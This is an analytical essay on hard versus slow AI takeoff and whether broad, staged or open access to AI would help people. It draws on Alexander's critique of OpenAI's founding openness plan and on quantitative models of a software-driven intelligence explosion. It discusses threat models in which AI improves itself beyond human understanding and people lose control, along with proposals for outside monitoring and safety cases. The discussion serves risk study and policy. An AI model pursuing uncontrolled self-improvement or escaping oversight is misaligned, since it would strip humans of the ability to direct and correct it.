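# Hard takeoff and the case for broad or staged access to AI

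## Takeoff, access, and the plan OpenAI started with

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Its length bears on whether developers should open their most capable systems to the public, release them in steps, or keep them back. The case for access usually depends on people having years to live with one generation of systems before a much stronger one arrives. If AI could go from useful to incomprehensible within weeks, giving many people access might achieve little, because nobody would have time to do much with it.

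The worry goes back at least to 1965, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes a present-day version in which researchers delegate part of the work of designing the next model to existing models, and each new model speeds up work on the one after it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build their more capable successors, partly or wholly without people. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by this process.

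### What counts as a hard takeoff

Writers differ over where takeoff starts and ends. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, defines it as the period between an AI reaching some threshold of capability, often "human-level", and becoming superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, lasts days to months, too short for people and institutions to respond while it happens. A slow takeoff, which some writers call soft, takes years, and weaker systems visibly change the world before the strongest arrive. The LessWrong entry gives two possible reasons for a slow takeoff: learning may need more computation than the hardware can supply, or the AI may have to try things in the real world and wait for the results.

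In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. In his toy example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and has started building a ring around the sun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set different bands in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, summarises them: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Language models did most of the report's drafting, and human researchers directed and checked it. On Bostrom's scale a two-month takeoff is moderate, though few legislatures could pass a law in that time.

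Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic output instead. His definition is quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a collection of such proposals. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

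Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose one company takes five years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence and sells nothing along the way. That rise in capability is moderate by Bostrom's bands. But the economy doesn't change until the company puts its system to work. If output then doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

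### Speed, jumps and spread

Disputes about takeoff often run together how fast capability grows, whether it grows in jumps, and how fast it spreads through society.

Growth without jumps can still be quick. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which changes only slightly in height from one millimetre to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

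For this reason the word "slow" is confusing. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post in the same debate, argues that many listeners take a slow takeoff to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, when the speaker means only that it will arrive smoothly. The post adds that smooth takeoffs would probably be somewhat quicker on average, because developers would use AI to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would start doing so in earnest only near the end. A commenter gave a numerical example. If superintelligence requires 10^34 arithmetic operations and the first AI that transforms the world requires 3 × 10^33, developers could get from the second to the first by enlarging the same design, without a jump. The step might take only a year, since it requires only about three times as much computing. The textbook published by CeSIA,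 a French centre for AI safety, also distinguishes speed from continuity, which concerns how surprising the change is.

Access to AI systems is less useful when progress is fast, because people have less time to work with each system before a stronger one replaces it. Jumps in capability also make access less useful, because people may learn little from a fault in today's model about a successor that behaves quite differently.

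Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the spread of an AI capability. It first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then reaches people in widely used products, and then measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing took two to four decades to appear. Software can spread much faster. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold for AI, partly because capable systems might help deploy themselves.

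Ajeya Cotra, also writing on Planned Obsolescence, describes how AI could become far more capable before the effects are widely visible. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI speeds up its own development and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, this feedback loop gets going only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so outsiders see signs earlier and the transformation takes a few years. She says many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

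Decisions about access mainly affect how quickly AI capabilities spread. When a company opens a model to the public, other people can use its capabilities sooner, but they don't get more time before the next model. What access can achieve depends on the usable interval, which is the time between the first useful AI system and the point at which people can no longer follow or direct what AI systems do.

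### Forms of access

A trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Someone who uses the model through the developer's servers can only send it requests, and the developer can log them, refuse them or close the user's account. The table lists access arrangements from most to least open.

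| Form of access | Example | What a user can do | What a user cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | DeepMind's 2022 paper on how to balance a model's size against its training data | Apply the method to a new model | Run Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained with it and did not release |
| Open weights | DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025 | Download the model, run it privately, retrain it, strip out its safeguards | Run the full version without expensive hardware |
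| Public service | ChatGPT, in free and paid versions | Give the model questions and tasks | Inspect or alter the weights, or keep the model if OpenAI withdraws it |
| Staged release | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in successively larger versions during 2019 | Use the versions available so far | Use the rest before the developer takes the next step |
| Trusted access | Google's AI co-scientist, which Google offered in 2025 to selected research organisations | Use the system after the developer's approval | Pass that access on to others |
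| Internal deployment only | The experimental OpenAI model that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in July 2025, at the time of its announcement | Use it as an employee, including for AI research | Use or test it from outside the company |

The order follows how much control the developer gives up, not how much an ordinary person gains. A published method is most useful to laboratories with large computing budgets, while someone with only a phone gets far more from a free public service. Broad access covers both public services and downloadable weights, but the developer can reverse only the first, because OpenAI can switch off an account overnight and no company can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

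One model can pass through several of these arrangements. Its developer may use it internally at first, then give vetted testers access, then open it to the public, perhaps with its most dangerous abilities blocked for everyone except the testers. Sarma and colleagues note that a developer might keep a system with human-level general ability internal for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Internal deployment is especially relevant to takeoff because the developer's staff could use the model to do AI research, so an intelligence explosion could begin before any outsider had access. One commenter on the terminology post thought the most concrete difference between kinds of takeoff was whether the process stays inside one project, company or country or happens across many.

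Supporters of access expect three benefits. Developers and the public learn from use, because people who rely on a system for many purposes run into faults that its makers did not think to test for. Access also lets others who hold capable systems resist a government, a company or an AI that tries to dominate them. Finally, it gives defenders time, for instance to fix flaws in software before attackers get a tool that finds them.

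### OpenAI's founding aim

The argument over whether a hard takeoff would defeat these purposes developed around the time OpenAI was founded. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

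Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their team announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit research company and said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. The company would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

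Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out, including the aim that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends the phrase at "as possible". Alexander's essay already quoted the aim without "safely". The longer version makes safety a limit on how widely OpenAI would distribute AI, which leaves room for withholding some of it.

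Altman was more categorical in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes in his essay. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. People who adapted it for their own purposes would not have to share the result. When Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander objected that a hard takeoff would leave too little time for anyone's share in the technology to matter.

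OpenAI's leaders soon moved away from the 2015 plan. Sutskever told Musk in an email that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. "Open", he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 while preparing to fight a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. A later mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, shows the change independently of the lawsuit. It promises to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) as widely and evenly as possible, whereas the 2015 plan was to distribute AI itself.

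By 2024 OpenAI was pointing to its free service, which it said hundreds of millions of people used every day, as the way it provided broad access to powerful AI. It still mentioned open-source contributions, but its main offer had changed from published research to a public service. An outsider with enough computing power could have used the research promised in 2015 to build a rival system, whereas a ChatGPT user can only use OpenAI's system for as long as OpenAI chooses to provide it.

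## The argument that a hard takeoff leaves too little time

Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI announced its founding. The essay argues that open research would help careless developers build something catastrophic. It also argues, in only two sentences, that a hard takeoff would leave people no time to benefit from AI systems of their own. Alexander writes that giving everyone an AI would be pointless because the first useful AI would arrive only shortly before events become "too confusing to model" and nobody "has" the AIs at all.

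With one unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Having an AI system helps people only while they can direct it.
2. In a hard takeoff, little time passes between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody can direct the systems any more.
3. People need longer than that to gain anything important from systems of their own.
4. So in a hard takeoff, giving everyone access achieves nothing.

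Alexander leaves out step 3, but the conclusion depends on it. Whether an interval is too short depends on what people want to do in it. A month, for example, is long enough to change a password but too short to write a constitution.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reposted what looks like an earlier version of Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay. In the repost, Alexander writes that a hard takeoff makes OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", while in the current version on his blog he concludes that the strategy "stops being useful". But he is more confident about the takeoff itself in the repost, where he says he expects AI to pass from below human to superhuman intelligence very quickly. On the blog he only asks what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy.

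### Why Alexander expected a jump

Alexander argues mostly from biology. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, he writes, but people had nuclear weapons only a few tens of thousands of years later. He imagines an IQ scale for animals, based on how much evolutionary work each brain required. Nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would look unimpressive for a long time and then overtake people almost at once.

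He also thinks that humans differ from chimpanzees through simple changes, such as a larger brain, and that the limits on human brain size have little to do with intelligence. A bigger head would not fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might raise the risk of cancer. Computers have neither problem. Once researchers understand the basic principles, perhaps well enough to build an AI at the level of a cow, they might reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero.

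The comparison with evolution suggests that the final stretch will be short relative to what came before, but it doesn't give a length in months. If evolution's final stretch took 40,000 years, the earlier one took 500 times as long. At the same ratio, a research programme that needed 50 years for the earlier stretch would finish the last one in about five weeks. But nothing in biology shows that AI research will follow the same ratio, and Paul Christiano later disputed the comparison when he argued for a slow takeoff.

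In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. He expected the winning design to use those resources fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive growth in either hardware or efficiency. He also noted that across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of 10,000, the network diameter, a measure of how many connections separate one neuron from another, stays at about 2.6, and that larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI followed the same pattern, ten times as many neurons would need more than ten times as many connections. Hibbard also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as resources, and that a system has to interact with the world to gain that knowledge.

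These points make a jump within weeks less likely but don't rule it out. The point about connections is only as strong as the analogy between brains and computers, and Alexander's argument from brain size depends on the same analogy.

### What he granted to OpenAI's plan

Alexander accepted that wide access makes sense if AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it and is easy to control. With a slow transition, he expected many systems of roughly equal strength, which people could adjust until they cooperated well. It would then matter who controlled them, and sharing them would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only one. Even then he thought the benefit modest, since Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft when it seemed unbeatable, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong.

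Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate even in a slow takeoff, because the early systems would need enormous resources and would earn money that their owners could spend on making them more intelligent. If he is right, a slow takeoff gives people time to use their access but does not by itself produce the balance of power that OpenAI wanted.

Alexander's second condition also matters for step 2 of the argument. Later in the essay he considers an AI that quickly becomes stronger than the US military "while still remaining well-behaved". Somebody would "have" that AI. Alexander concedes that Dr. Evil, the imaginary villain from Altman's interview, would then be a real danger, and he concludes that OpenAI should not give him its research. So a fast takeoff leaves nobody in charge only if people also lose control of the systems. People might still direct an obedient AI whose reasoning they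 could no longer follow, just as a passenger can tell a pilot where to go without knowing how to fly. Who had access would then matter a great deal, however fast the takeoff was.

### A test for access

Step 3 compares two lengths of time, so one can write it as an inequality. Let T be the usable interval. Let D be the delay between the first useful AI and the day on which other people have it, and U the time they then need to make use of it. Access can help only if

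D + U < T.

The table applies this test to intervals of one month, one year and five years, assuming that other people get the system three months after it first exists (D = 3). All the numbers are illustrative.

| What people do with the system | Months needed (U) | D + U | Interval of 1 month | Interval of 12 months | Interval of 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a dangerous fault and report it | 0.5 | 3.5 | Too late | In time | In time |
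| Repair widely used software | 6 | 9 | Too late | In time, with 3 months left | In time |
| Pass a law and put it into force | 24 | 27 | Too late | Too late | In time, with 33 months left |

If the interval is one month, all three tasks fail because it ends before anyone outside has the system. If the developer released the system on the first day, people could still find and report the fault, but they could not finish the slower tasks. If the interval is five years, even a nine-month delay would leave time for all three. The release date matters most for intervals between these two. If the interval is one year, delaying release by nine months instead of three would mean the software repairs were finished at 15 months, which is too late.

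A delay of several months is realistic. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. The delay is similar for downloadable models. Alexander, revising his old objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), estimates that the best downloadable models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

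The time people need is hard to shorten, because people and institutions do not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this by imagining that the past century's technological change had happened as it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It also describes how, when the United States was approving its first COVID vaccines, the regulator held a key meeting almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In a one-month takeoff, a delay of that length would use up nearly all of the available time. Rushed decisions can also be worse. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite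 different and filled with far more risks".

Passing the test does not guarantee that access helps. People may get a system in time but find it too weak for their purpose, or they may put it to bad use.

### When the interval starts

The length of the interval depends on what counts as the first useful AI. Alexander's example begins with a toy system as smart as a cow and ends a month later with one that nobody understands. Real systems became useful long before they matched people at everything. The public has had ChatGPT since late 2022, so if everyday usefulness is the standard, the interval has already lasted almost four years. Sarma and colleagues describe a model of takeoff in which, under many assumptions, AI transforms much of the world before it reaches full human-level ability. They also cite tests from 2024 in which AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks,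 though the humans improved more when given extra time.

An early start doesn't answer Alexander's argument if the early systems can't do what people want access for. A chatbot that helps with homework doesn't give people the means to resist a superintelligence. The interval for that purpose starts only when much stronger systems appear, and it might be very short. The same takeoff could leave years for finding faults in ordinary software but only weeks for building a counterweight to the strongest AI.

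Outsiders may also fail to notice the start of a hard takeoff. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines the speed of a takeoff as the rate at which the AI systems become more intelligent, regardless of what people see happening around them.

### Losing track one field at a time

Alexander writes as if people would lose the ability to check AI's work in every field at once, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology can advance through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments. People might still be able to judge whether a new drug works after they can no longer check an AI's mathematics.

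A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) supports the point about experiments. It compares how long a regular agent and a superintelligent one take to solve the same task by testing hypotheses. In a hard version with 75% noise, the superintelligent agent was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the regular agent wasted time on unproductive hypotheses. The superintelligent agent took 13 steps, barely more than the 12 it took in the easier version. Its greater intelligence let it skip useless tests, but it still had to carry out the useful ones, and in the physical world each of those takes a minimum amount of time. The simulation counts steps, so it cannot show how many days a takeoff would last, and it provides little evidence about fields in which a test is just a computation.

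Those fields include AI research and computer security, which matter most for control and consist largely of work on software, where results come back quickly. If people first lose track of the systems that design other AI systems, understanding drug trials won't help them much. A gradual loss of understanding lengthens the usable interval only if people can still supervise AI research after they have lost track of other fields.

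### Access before the interval begins

The argument concerns what people can do after the first useful AI appears, so they could still prepare before then. The 2016 risk analysis *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* argues that if a hard takeoff is likely, designers must get the initial AI right beforehand, because they will not be able to adjust it once takeoff begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They want many parties, within and across countries, to keep their access to the most advanced AI, and they want AI tools for reasoning, deal-making and advice to be in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is under way.

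Preparation of this kind reduces U. Suppose again that a law takes 24 months, but legislators have done 20 months of the work in advance, after seeing what weaker systems can do. The remaining four months plus a three-month delay make seven months, so a law that would have been too late for a one-year interval now arrives in time. It would still be too late for a one-month interval unless legislators had finished it beforehand.

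Early access is much less useful as a guarantee of a share in the final system. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer could publish its work while advanced AI is still far off and stop when the critical stage approaches. It would then get the near-term benefits of openness and might avoid the long-term drawbacks. But a policy that the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share, and many people favour openness because they fear that one group will monopolise AI. OpenAI's retreat from its 2015 plan shows how easily a developer can change its policy.

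### Access for warning and oversight

Some supporters of openness had aims other than equal power. Hibbard wanted the public to oppose secret AI projects strongly enough that governments would look for them and stop them. He compared such projects to Volkswagen's emissions software, which the company could misdescribe because it was a trade secret. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and ethics board. She suggested that a developer might publish an AI's objective function, which specifies what the system is optimised to achieve, but withhold the code that does the optimising. Bostrom also thought that societies could plan better if they knew what AI systems could do and what developers intended, and that developers could share this information without releasing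 code. But he noted that, in a simple model, more transparency about capabilities makes developers race harder.

Kokotajlo's proposal is a good test of Alexander's argument because Kokotajlo takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and still wants more openness. He used to think openness would intensify the race between developers, but came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He fears that a tiny group of company leaders and US executive branch officials will decide in secret whether a superhuman system is safe. He proposes that companies publish the abilities of their internal models and a "safety case" explaining why those models do not endanger the public. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, while keeping the weights secret.

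Outsiders do not need an AI as strong as the developer's for any of this, so Alexander's argument against giving everyone their own AI does not refute it. The inequality still applies, but the delay is shorter and less time is needed. A company can publish a test score in a day, but officials then have to understand it and agree on a response. Even a prompt warning could change nothing in a one-month takeoff, though it might persuade a government to order a pause if the takeoff lasted a year.

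Legitimacy depends less on how long the takeoff lasts. If the public has debated a developer's plans in advance, the developer has a better claim to public consent, even if nobody has time to debate them again during the takeoff.

### Futile access and harmful access

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that access would do no good in a hard takeoff. A shortage of time also hinders blackmailers and terrorists, who have to obtain a system and carry out a plan before the interval ends. Showing that access would do harm requires a further premise, either that someone can cause damage with shared AI faster than others can benefit from it or that sharing makes the takeoff itself more dangerous.

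Ilya Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI should become less open. He was worried about a hard takeoff in which building AI safely takes more work than building it carelessly. Publishing everything would then give an unscrupulous person with enough hardware an easy route to an unsafe AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the passage on his blog. Alexander relies on the same assumptions in his story, in which the careless Dr. Amoral turns the careful Dr. Good's published work into a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that openness could leave the leading developer unable to pause without losing its lead.

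The difference between futile and harmful access matters to anyone who is unsure how fast takeoff will be. Let p be the probability of a hard takeoff, B the benefit of access if takeoff is slow, and H the harm that access does if takeoff is hard. The expected value of access is then

(1 − p)B − pH.

If access does neither good nor harm in a hard takeoff, H is zero and the result is positive for any p below 1. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff is 90% likely should then still favour access, as long as giving it takes few resources. If the harm were, say, nine times the benefit, access would be worth giving only when p is below 10%.

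Alexander thought the benefits of openness were too unclear to justify the risk, because he was comparing a world where rich people have better AI than everyone else with one where AI has probably destroyed the human race. His case for keeping AI research closed therefore rests mainly on the danger from careless developers, since a shortage of time would by itself be a reason to think OpenAI's plan useless, but not dangerous.

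## How long the interval could be

Alexander's comparison with evolution did not include an estimate of how long the usable interval would last, but other researchers have since tried to calculate one from data on AI research. Much of this work concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. A developer can use better software in further research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

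### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer uses its best AI systems for AI research. Suppose these systems find a way to run an equally capable model on half the computing power. The developer can then run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and they should find the next improvement sooner. If the systems instead find a way to train a more capable model, the developer gets better automated researchers.

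In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that this workforce could amount to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate is based on OpenAI's hardware, which can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. Chan and colleagues divide that by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. They assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate this work.

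Even a workforce of millions would not necessarily make progress accelerate, because new ideas may become harder to find. Chan and colleagues model both effects with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the number of effective researchers. Lambda (λ) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and beta (β) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

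After full automation, research labour comes from the software itself. Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A, so that software twice as good provides twice as many effective researchers. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate shrinks as software improves and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before.

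### From full automation to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

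By recent estimates, better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and calculate that they would take 17 months. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. By the same formula, the pace takes nine or ten months to double and then only seven or eight more to reach ten times its starting value. About two months after that, the formula gives an infinite value for software quality, so it must have stopped being accurate by then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast.

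The table repeats the calculation for other values of r. It keeps β at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | Never; progress slows down |
| 1.0 | The same | Never; progress stays steady |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 31 months |
| 1.39 (the worked case) | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
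| 1.9 | 46% shorter | About 9 months |

The first doubling alone takes 4.5 months, so none of these cases is a takeoff of a few weeks. A faster start would shorten them all. If developers had already doubled their pace by the time they automated the last research task, the 17 months would become about 8.5.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth economists usually assume that duplicated work limits the gain to a factor of two at most. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving r at 1.39 would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

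### What could slow the loop

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The estimates of r are supposed to include these diminishing returns, but they may do so badly. Developers were adding computing power quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings larger gains in larger training runs. If many improvements work like that, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true r could be higher.

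Some critics expect diminishing returns or other basic limits to prevent the rapid emergence of AI systems beyond human comprehension and control. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts the AI researcher François Chollet among them. Historical data can't settle the question, because economists have tested these growth models on rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

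Experiments also need computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would have to share that computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle by themselves, since they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for final training runs by the same proportion. But it is unclear whether experiments have to grow, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it.

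Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer has more computing power. Actual algorithms probably depend less on scale, but an automated workforce could still produce good ideas that its developer has to wait years to use.

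Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well because an AI agent can change a training procedure and measure the result. It suits biology less well because many biological tests take place in a laboratory.

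A task that is hard to automate can limit overall progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the computing power needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency nearly doubles once and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. They expect the biggest gains where it is easy to check whether a change worked.

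Faster automation can overcome this problem in principle. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which AI automates tasks in both software and hardware research quickly enough to keep growth accelerating. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

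Long training runs are the most direct limit on speed. They can currently take three months or more, and a larger workforce can't shorten them simply by splitting up the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop its generation time. If that time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, however much each generation improves.

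Infinite growth would require generation times to shrink towards zero. Ord describes a toy example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a similar possibility for software, in which AI shortens the training of its successors, which can then shorten training again, though they don't claim that this could go on for ever.

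Ord thinks the time needed for each round of improvement would reach a minimum. A developer can change the software tools around a model within seconds, but better methods for the main training run take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. A developer who made only the quick changes would probably soon run out of things to improve. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens each round, then continue at a faster but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off.

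A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but allows a very fast takeoff. If progress were ten times as fast as today and each new model took three months, every model would be two and a half years of today's progress ahead of the one before. People outside the company would see a few enormous jumps. As Ord notes, they would lose the chance to learn from the harms caused by systems of intermediate strength. Developers could release smaller improvements by repeatedly updating one model after its main training run, or they could shorten the runs with more efficient training. It is unclear how much either method can achieve.

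### Why the estimates differ

Chan and colleagues start their clock at full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for progress to keep accelerating if a developer stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

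They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They estimate the returns to research at 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which is 9% a point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to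 sustain itself, though the effect of each additional point is probably increasing.

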